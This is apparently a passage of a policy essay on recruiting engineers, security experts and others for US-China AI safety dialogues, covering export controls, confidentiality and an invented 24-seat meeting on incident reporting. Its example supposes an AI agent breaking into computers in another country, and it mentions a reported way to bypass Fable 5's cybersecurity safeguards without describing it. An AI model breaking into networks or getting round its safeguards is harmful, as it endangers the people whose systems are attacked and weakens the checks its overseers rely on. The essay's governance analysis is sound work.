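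Incident definitions are probably the best subject for involving company engineers. If the group proposes reporting every case in which an agent tries to reach a blocked website, an engineer may know that this would produce hundreds of reports a week and make the serious ones hard to find. She can say that the definition is too broad and suggest counting only the agents that succeed, but giving the actual number would reveal how often her employer's agents try. Bucknall and colleagues see a common definition as a basis for national reporting systems that can work together, and two countries can agree on a definition without sharing information about past incidents.

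Employers have good reason to keep their engineers out of discussions of training methods. Even learning that an experiment failed helps a competitor, who can then avoid spending months and a lot of computing power on the same idea. Academics can discuss published training research without company staff, but they may not know which published methods still work on the largest models.

### Export controls and listed institutions

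American export controls cover some kinds of technical knowledge as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it, so the controls can apply to a dialogue held in California as well as one held in Beijing.

On 12 June 2026 the US government applied this idea to particular AI models, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals anywhere. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order included its own foreign employees, and it disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit what Fable 5 will do in cybersecurity. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access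 to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

The order's legal basis was disputed. Loveless sets out the case for the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. The argument is that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that if officials believed foreigners could unlock dangerous cyber abilities, it was prudent to stop access first and examine the evidence later. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* points out that it was unclear whether existing law lets the government treat using a model like transferring technical knowledge.

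The Commerce Department first exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. On 30 June it removed the licence requirement for both Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The restriction had lasted 18 days. It limited access to the models but did not forbid engineers to talk about them. It may still make companies more cautious, because a dialogue takes months to arrange and the rules for a model changed in an afternoon.

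American export controls generally do not cover published information or talks at conferences that anyone interested can attend. A private dialogue under the Chatham House Rule is not open in this way, so an engineer who reveals an unpublished technique there may have less legal protection than if she had presented it at an open conference. Much unpublished knowledge about AI needs no export licence, though this depends on what it is and who receives it.

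The rules are stricter for institutions on the US Entity List, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. A company normally needs a licence to give a listed institution any technology covered by the export rules, including technology it could share freely with most other foreigners. Under the listing, Americans can still meet the academy's staff and discuss published papers with them, but an unplanned technical answer is risky. This is a problem because the academy is a natural participant in these dialogues. Its then chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, signed the 2024 IDAIS statement from Beijing, and the academy belongs to China's AI safety association.

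Organisations sometimes respond to a listing by doing more than the law requires. In 2019 the engineering association IEEE stopped employees of Huawei, which was on the list, from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. A company lawyer with little time before a meeting might likewise find it easier to tell an engineer not to attend than to work out what she is allowed to say.

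Universities may also ask academics to check a partner's name against sanctions lists and consider the partner's links to the military. Chinese participants must also consider China's laws on state secrets and restricted technology exports, so American permission is not enough.

### Confidentiality and competition law

An engineer usually has a contractual duty to protect her employer's secrets, and perhaps those of its customers. The Chatham House Rule does not help, because it allows participants to use what they hear, and that use is what worries an employer. A company that lets staff reveal a trade secret without a confidentiality agreement may also lose legal protection for it. Even with an agreement, the company would struggle to prove that a laboratory in another country had used the information.

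Competition law matters when several companies attend, even if they all come from one country. Competitors may generally work together on safety standards, but they risk breaking the law if they exchange prices or release plans, or agree to hold back products. Discussing how to measure a dangerous ability therefore carries fairly low legal risk. But if engineers from three companies agree not to release any model above a certain score, their lawyers may worry that a regulator will treat this as an agreement to restrict competition. The companies can avoid much of this risk by recommending a threshold and letting each developer or government decide whether to adopt it.

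These limits help explain why companies can contribute more easily to the Singapore exchange than to a private comparison of unreleased models. The exchange's research priorities require little confidential information.

### Whether to leave engineers out

The case for leaving engineers out of a dialogue is that a company cannot take back a training method once it has been revealed, while the benefit of having engineers present is uncertain. Academics and evaluators can work out a good deal from published research, including how to describe a test and what a warning should contain. They can also speak more freely than engineers, who add little if they answer every question by saying they cannot comment. Leaving engineers out may be sensible for a first meeting between people who distrust each other.

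The opposing argument is that a group without engineers will discuss systems that developers have already replaced. IAPS accepts that talks limited to published research may be less productive than those where people can describe problems in unreleased models. Access is a problem even with current models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to National Law Review, but Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 went to far fewer users. An academic testing Fable 5 might see only a refusal, while a company engineer knows what the model can do without those safeguards.

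This argument is strong for evaluation and incident reporting, where a little practical knowledge can prevent a serious mistake. An engineer can tell the group that a proposed test is out of date without describing the model that made it so. Listeners may guess that her employer has a more capable model, but the employer may accept that risk if the alternative is an international standard that its own staff consider useless. The argument is much weaker for training methods, because most of the knowledge that would bring the discussion up to date would also help a rival build a better model.

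## How organisers recruit missing groups

An organiser who decides that company engineers are worth the risk still has to persuade them and their employers to take part. Organisers also have to persuade the biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists who seldom appear on the participant lists of the scientist-led dialogues. Amine, Tint and Johnston, in *Recruitment*, describe this work as identifying, attracting, screening and selecting participants. They met resistance when organising dialogues between communities with a long history of tension, partly because their project was new and the people they wanted were busy. Senior engineers may resist an unfamiliar AI dialogue for similar reasons.

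### Where the advice comes from

Guest and colleagues give the most detailed advice on AI dialogues, drawing on past events, handbooks for Track 2 organisers and their own experience of AI governance. They looked for past meetings where people from different countries, preferably rivals, tried to reduce the risks of a powerful technology. They chose Pugwash, Asilomar and a series of workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019 and brings together participants from Eastern and Western countries, but they did not search systematically. Nobody has tested their advice by experiment, for example by sending two kinds of invitation and comparing who accepts. They tell organisers to depart from a recommendation if the reason for it does not apply.

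The 2023 guide draws most on two handbooks, USIP's *Conducting Track II Peacemaking* (2010), by Heidi and Guy Burgess, and Jones's *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015). All three writers have long experience, but mainly of violent conflicts, often between groups within one country. Their advice about trust and reputation should apply to any meeting of rivals, but they had no reason to consider an engineer whose employer fears for its trade secrets. Agreement between the guide and the handbooks is weak confirmation, because the guide took many of its recommendations from them. Fisher and colleagues call their model for choosing a form of dialogue "prescriptive and tentative" in some areas, because the evidence on what works is thin.

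After seven years of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, participant R. David Edelman told Brookings that it rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Ryan Hass, another participant, added that some meetings seem to achieve nothing and then a later one makes sudden progress. An organiser could conclude that an invitation should explain what the guest's own country or employer stands to gain, and should not promise results from a single meeting. However, Edelman and Hass were describing a dialogue that lasted, and organisers whose dialogues collapsed because nobody would come have less reason to give interviews.

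### From a problem to a list of people

The guides' advice fits into a sequence, though nobody has tested it as a whole. The organiser states the problem, lists the knowledge, access and influence needed to address it, and compares that list with the confirmed participants. The organiser then approaches the missing groups through people those groups trust, agrees terms with employers, prepares participants from different fields, and reviews the gaps after each meeting.

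The problem a dialogue addresses has to be specific enough to show who should be invited. "How can countries cooperate on AI incidents?" would justify inviting almost anyone. "What should a government tell another within a day of learning that an AI agent has broken into a foreign network?" points to people who have investigated break-ins, people who can read an agent's records and people who know how a foreign ministry handles a warning.

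It helps to write this list before choosing names, because organisers naturally begin with people they know. Peter Jones warns in Canadian Government Executive that a small elite who think alike can come to dominate Track 2. He reports that some practitioners deliberately try not to rely too heavily on "the usual suspects". The list is also more useful if it describes what somebody has done. "Someone who has decided whether to report an attack to a minister" is more specific than "cybersecurity expert", which could mean a professor of cryptography.

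The organiser should compare the list with confirmed participants rather than invitations, which make a meeting look more complete than it is. An engineer who has accepted but still needs her employer's approval has not yet filled a gap. The organiser should also check whether each specialist will have a counterpart from the other country.

Guest and colleagues adapt criteria from the handbooks for choosing individual participants. They want people who respect the meeting's norms, have useful connections and keep an open mind about official positions. Participants should also understand how hard the problem is, technically and politically, and want to solve it. They should get on well with others and have a reputation for being thoughtful, honest and trustworthy. USIP adds availability, which rules out many famous people.

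None of these criteria specifies a field of expertise. They can help an organiser choose between two biologists, but an organiser who relied only on them might assemble a group of pleasant, well-connected people, none of whom has run a biological test.

Guest and colleagues also recommend inviting people with different views of the other country, so that outsiders cannot dismiss the whole group as hawks or doves. USIP says that in peace talks, an organiser who speaks only to moderates cannot change the minds of anyone more extreme. However, people with no interest in the goal are likely to disrupt a meeting, so USIP advises screening candidates before inviting them. For a technical dialogue, an informal conversation about the problem should be enough to tell whether an engineer has useful doubts about whether a test works or intends to lecture the other side about its government.

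### Approaching people who may refuse

People can easily turn down an invitation from a stranger in a rival country. USIP advises outside organisers to work with local partners, who can build trust with participants before the meeting and correct cultural mistakes. It gives the example of John Paul Lederach, a well-known peacebuilder who speaks fluent Spanish and had studied the local culture before he ran a mediation course in Guatemala. Yet after two participants acted out a scene he had designed, another told them, "You two looked like gringos!" An American organiser who reads Chinese could similarly misjudge how a Chinese university will understand an invitation.

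The first IDAIS meeting had respected hosts in more than one country. FAR organised it with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation, which promotes international discussion, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Yao and Zhang were among the conveners, so a Chinese scientist could hear about the meeting from one of them and not only from a Western non-profit. Other groups would need different go-betweens. An engineer might listen to a former colleague or the Frontier Model Forum, an incident responder to someone from the FIRST association, and a biosecurity expert to a member of NTI's Forum.

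Organisers who recruit through personal contacts tend to reach the same people, and one alternative is to let people apply. Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub advertised a discussion workshop on their page *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*. Anyone could register, subject to the hosts' approval, and 38 people had signed up when the page was saved. Open registration suits an event about published research. The organiser of a confidential meeting could use such a workshop to find specialists and invite some of them later.

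The next table gives the most likely reason each group would refuse to take part, with a possible remedy. The remedies for problems with academic credit, employers' consent and security clearance are inferences from how people in these groups work, and nobody has compared them with alternatives.

| Group | Usual reason for refusing | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Academic AI scientists | The meeting takes time from research and earns no academic credit | A short meeting with preparation online; a technical paper that willing participants can sign |
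| Company engineers | The employer fears losing secrets | Written terms on topics, documents and checks of any published text |
| Government evaluators | They need permission and may seem to speak for their government | An invitation through the agency; attendance in an unofficial capacity; no duty to sign a statement |
| Biosecurity and cybersecurity experts | Clearance or disclosure rules limit what they can say and whom they can meet | Public or fictional cases; an agenda and guest list early enough for a security office to check |
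| Security-policy specialists, and anyone else who meets a rival | Critics at home may call them naive or disloyal | A clear statement of purpose; participants from several countries; a choice about being named |

**Scientists.** An interesting technical question may attract scientists more than an appeal to international cooperation would. Guest and colleagues report that Paul Berg, the main organiser of Asilomar, thought its discussions of how to disable bacteria kept the scientists engaged in the rest of the conference. Publishing a paper about the method afterwards would give academics something to show their universities, but a publication deadline may push the group to agree too soon.

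**Engineers.** Companies may offer someone from their policy team in place of an engineer. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues), a student project at the Geneva Graduate Institute based on an expert survey and interviews, recommends involving the teams that develop models instead. The difference is easy to miss on a guest list. CISS, the Tsinghua centre that co-runs the Brookings dialogue, recorded *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast with people experienced in Track 2. One segment covered the first-hand experience that industry can contribute, and one guest was Fu Hongyu, who directs the AI governance centre at the Alibaba Research Institute. He may know a great deal about how Alibaba handles risk, but an organiser with questions about a particular test might need to ask him for an introduction to the people who ran it.

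The employer should set out the terms of its consent before the engineer travels. The terms could list which topics are allowed and which are excluded, let her decline any question without giving a reason, and forbid participants to exchange code or internal documents. The company could check a draft report for its own secrets, but it should not be able to veto the conclusions, because then the other participants would not trust them. Guest and colleagues suggest similar rules against sharing technical specifics. They also think that people can overstate the danger of capability diffusion, since a researcher who wants to reveal an insight can already publish it. An employer might answer that its lawyers can review a paper before publication but not a remark at dinner. If it refuses to send the engineer for that reason, a safety researcher who does not work on making models more capable may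 be an acceptable compromise.

USIP observes that the more powerful party in a conflict often stays away because it sees no benefit in coming or fears having to give something up. Frontier companies are in a similar position. They could gain an early chance to explain that a proposed reporting rule would not work. The other participants may also need persuading to accept the companies' presence. Experts whom Ebner and colleagues consulted ranked companies lowest of all the actors in AI governance, largely because of doubts about their profit motives, transparency and accountability. The organiser can help by telling everyone what a company's engineer has been invited to contribute and what she is not allowed to discuss.

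**Security experts.** Americans with a security clearance generally have to report foreign travel and some contacts with foreigners, and former intelligence staff may need approval before they publish. Three weeks' notice of a meeting is therefore too short for some of them. When inviting serving officials, the organiser should describe the experience it needs, because the agency may choose whom to send and could otherwise send a diplomat when the meeting needs a tester.

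**Anyone meeting a rival.** Governments sometimes disown unofficial talks. George Shultz recalls in his *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that as US Secretary of State he was often "somewhat leery" of Track 2. More than once he had his officials tell a foreign government that the United States had nothing to do with an initiative. Guest and colleagues advise making clear that participants represent only themselves, keeping to AI instead of relations between the countries, and pointing out that rivals have often talked about shared dangers. USIP advises organisers to ask what might happen to each participant if an embarrassing story became public, and to plan for it with them. Organisers should never promise complete secrecy, because they probably cannot keep that promise. Guest and colleagues add that hiding the guest list from governments is neither possible nor desirable.

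Some people will refuse anyway, and USIP recommends having others in mind who could fill the same role. If each person has a 50% chance of accepting, independently of the others, an organiser with six names has an 89% chance of filling two seats, and one with seven has a 94% chance. The 50% figure is invented for illustration, and refusals are seldom independent. If a company forbids its staff to attend, seven names from that company are no better than one, so the reserve list should cover several employers.

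### Money, place and language

Guest and colleagues advise organisers to find a funder without strong political ties. This protects recruitment as well as reputation, because some people will not attend a meeting they consider biased. In Canadian Government Executive, Jones says organisers should refuse money if the funder demands conditions and be completely open about who is paying. According to USIP, some funders design the whole process themselves and look for someone to carry it out. Organisers should therefore settle who controls the invitations before accepting a grant. Money from a single AI developer would be especially awkward, since its competitors might not send their engineers.

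Guest and colleagues suggest a venue that is comfortable and easy to reach, with room for shared meals and excursions, in a country that gives neither side a symbolic advantage. Singapore and Switzerland both have fairly good relations with the United States and China. Visas matter as much as symbolism, and USIP warns that officials may refuse them when relations are bad. It values places where people can meet without first getting official permission. Singapore has an advantage here because in 2024 it lifted its visa requirement for short visits by Chinese citizens. Meeting online, as NTI's working groups did, avoids the need for visas but also removes the walks and dinners at which people speak more freely.

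An organiser who invites only fluent English speakers will get an easier discussion but may not notice the good candidates this excludes. Guest and colleagues prefer interpreters who know machine learning and who attend only to interpret. A shared glossary also helps, and compiling one can itself build cooperation. Guest and colleagues cite one that seems to have helped American and Chinese experts work together on nuclear security. If the group includes several professions, the glossary should also cover differences in how they use terms. "Incident" may mean a confirmed break-in to a responder and any unexpected behaviour to an AI engineer, even if both are speaking English.

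### Preparing participants and reviewing the gaps

Each profession could write two pages for the others on what it counts as evidence and which mistakes outsiders usually make. Familiar examples also save time. Fujimoto and Benz chose nuclear weapons as their main comparison for military AI partly because AI researchers already have some intuitions about deterrence. USIP recommends giving participants with less experience of such meetings extra time to prepare. It also suggests letting participants write some of the ground rules, because people are more likely to follow rules they helped make.

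During the meeting, a facilitator can supply a missing fact, point out that two people are using a word differently or comment on how the discussion is going. Guest and colleagues take an example from Jones, in which two groups were stuck because each thought its own side's politics were messy and the other's orderly, so each expected the other to act first. Jones got them moving by pointing out that they held the same belief about each other. Participants should also know how little influence some of their colleagues have, or they may feel betrayed when an engineer supports a safety measure and her company then does the opposite.

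After each meeting, the organiser can list the questions nobody could answer, the claims nobody could check and the proposals nobody could take to a decision-maker. The list shows what knowledge, access and influence the group lacks, and so whom to look for next. Asking people why they declined also helps, since they may have objected to one session or funder rather than to the dialogue itself.

### Choices that conflict

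How open a dialogue should be depends on its purpose. Two governments may need privacy to explore an incident channel, while a proposed limit on biological research has to be acceptable to people who were not there. USIP says organisers should never involve the media in sensitive talks. Asilomar's organisers did invite journalists, and Berg thought this made the results more legitimate because nobody could call it a secretive meeting of scientists. An organiser who publishes only some participants' names should say that the list is incomplete, as Guest and colleagues advise, and could add how many people came from each profession and country, so that outsiders can see whether any biologists took part without learning who they were.

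Jones describes an "Autonomy Dilemma" in which influential insiders can get an idea heard by officials but may have few new ones, while independent thinkers may have new ideas but struggle to get them heard. CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty* (2021) recounts that John Burton, a former Australian diplomat who pioneered Track Two dialogues in the 1960s, wanted no officials at all because he expected them to defend fixed positions. Jones often sees retired officials as a way to resolve the dilemma, since they have credibility in government and more freedom to think.

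The dilemma is harder in AI because technical knowledge goes out of date so quickly. A retired official still knows how a ministry works, but a famous scientist may never have used the tools a company uses to test its latest model. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) emphasises the Turing Award winners who worked with governance experts at the IDAIS meeting in Venice. Their names help a public statement reach more people. When the task is to design a test or an incident report, most of the seats should go to people who do that work now, with senior figures making introductions beforehand and hearing the results afterwards. The head of a company's safety team may have enough seniority and current technical knowledge to fill both roles. USIP prefers mid-level leaders for a similar reason, because they can spread ideas through large organisations.

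Guest and colleagues generally favour inviting countries other than the United States and China to dialogues between the two, even though agreement becomes harder and the guest list may tilt towards American allies. These third countries have useful expertise, and people may see a meeting of two great powers as illegitimate. A wider group also makes it harder for critics to accuse a participant of private dealings with a rival. Inviting neutral countries or China's partners would correct the tilt, but those guests may have less relevant experience. This conflict is easier to manage if every third-country guest fills a gap on the list. For example, a Singaporean evaluator who has compared test results across countries would belong on any list. A guest invited only to represent a region takes a seat from someone else and may resent the role. Talks on purely bilateral matters, such as who answers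 a telephone in Washington or Beijing, need few outsiders.

**Continuity or new expertise.** USIP finds that most Track 2 processes work best when the same people keep meeting, because replacements were not there when the group built its trust. It advises organisers to remind participants how much time they have already put in. But a group that never changes cannot add expertise it lacks. An organiser could keep about two-thirds of the participants and reserve the other seats for specialists the last review found missing. That is roughly the share of signatories in Shanghai who had signed an earlier IDAIS statement. New specialists should join in pairs, one from each side, so that neither has to convince an established group alone.

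### An illustrative meeting with 24 seats

Suppose an organiser has 24 seats for a meeting on when a government should report an AI incident to another government. The numbers and replies in this example are invented. Twenty-four is more than the 15 to 20 participants that Fisher and colleagues give as the usual size of a Track 2 workshop, so the organiser plans to do much of the work in small groups. Facilitators and interpreters do not count towards the 24.

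The organiser first narrows the subject to incidents in which an AI agent breaks into computers in another country, so the meeting doesn't need biologists. It still needs people who can confirm a break-in, read the agent's records, judge why it acted as it did, predict how a government would interpret a warning, and say what a company may legally disclose. Because the meeting is Track 1.5, government evaluators and staff of national response teams can attend.

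| Group | United States | China | Third countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity responders | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Company engineers | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Security-policy specialists | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Evaluators | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Lawyers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Academic AI scientists | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 4 | 24 |

Two months before the meeting, all four American and Chinese responders decline their invitations. The organiser could easily fill their seats with AI scientists who have been hoping to be invited, but then nobody at the meeting from either country could explain how a response team confirms an attack.

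The organiser asks the responders why they declined. Their employers object to a session on how past intruders got in, because it might reveal unrepaired flaws. The organiser replaces that session with a fictional break-in and offers to keep the responders' names off the published list. The responders still decline because they do not want to meet people whose colleagues they suspect of attacking them. The organiser then turns to the reserve list. A retired head of an American response team accepts, as does a Chinese university researcher who has helped companies recover from attacks. The other two seats go to responders from two more third countries whose teams have worked with both American and Chinese colleagues. The group still includes six people with experience of incidents, and it now has nine Americans, nine Chinese and six others.

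This group can discuss how to confirm a break-in and what a warning should contain. It knows less about how the American and Chinese teams work today, so the organiser drops the agenda item on who should receive the warning. The organiser also sends the draft to the responders who declined to attend. They can comment in writing, which is less risky for them than being seen at the meeting.

If only the Chinese responders had refused, the problem would have been harder to handle. The two Americans would have had no Chinese counterparts and might have felt that they were sharing information without getting any in return. One of the Americans could have commented in writing instead, freeing a seat for another third-country responder. If nobody with experience of incidents had accepted, the organiser would have done better to postpone the question of thresholds and hold a smaller meeting of engineers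 and lawyers on what companies can report to their own governments.

Participants at the meeting agree that a government should send a first warning within 24 hours of confirming a break-in. In the review, the organiser notices that nobody could say how long confirmation takes when the intruder is an AI agent that leaves thousands of scattered traces. The retired team leader and the Chinese researcher who attended the first meeting then invite the American and Chinese responders again, asking them only that question.
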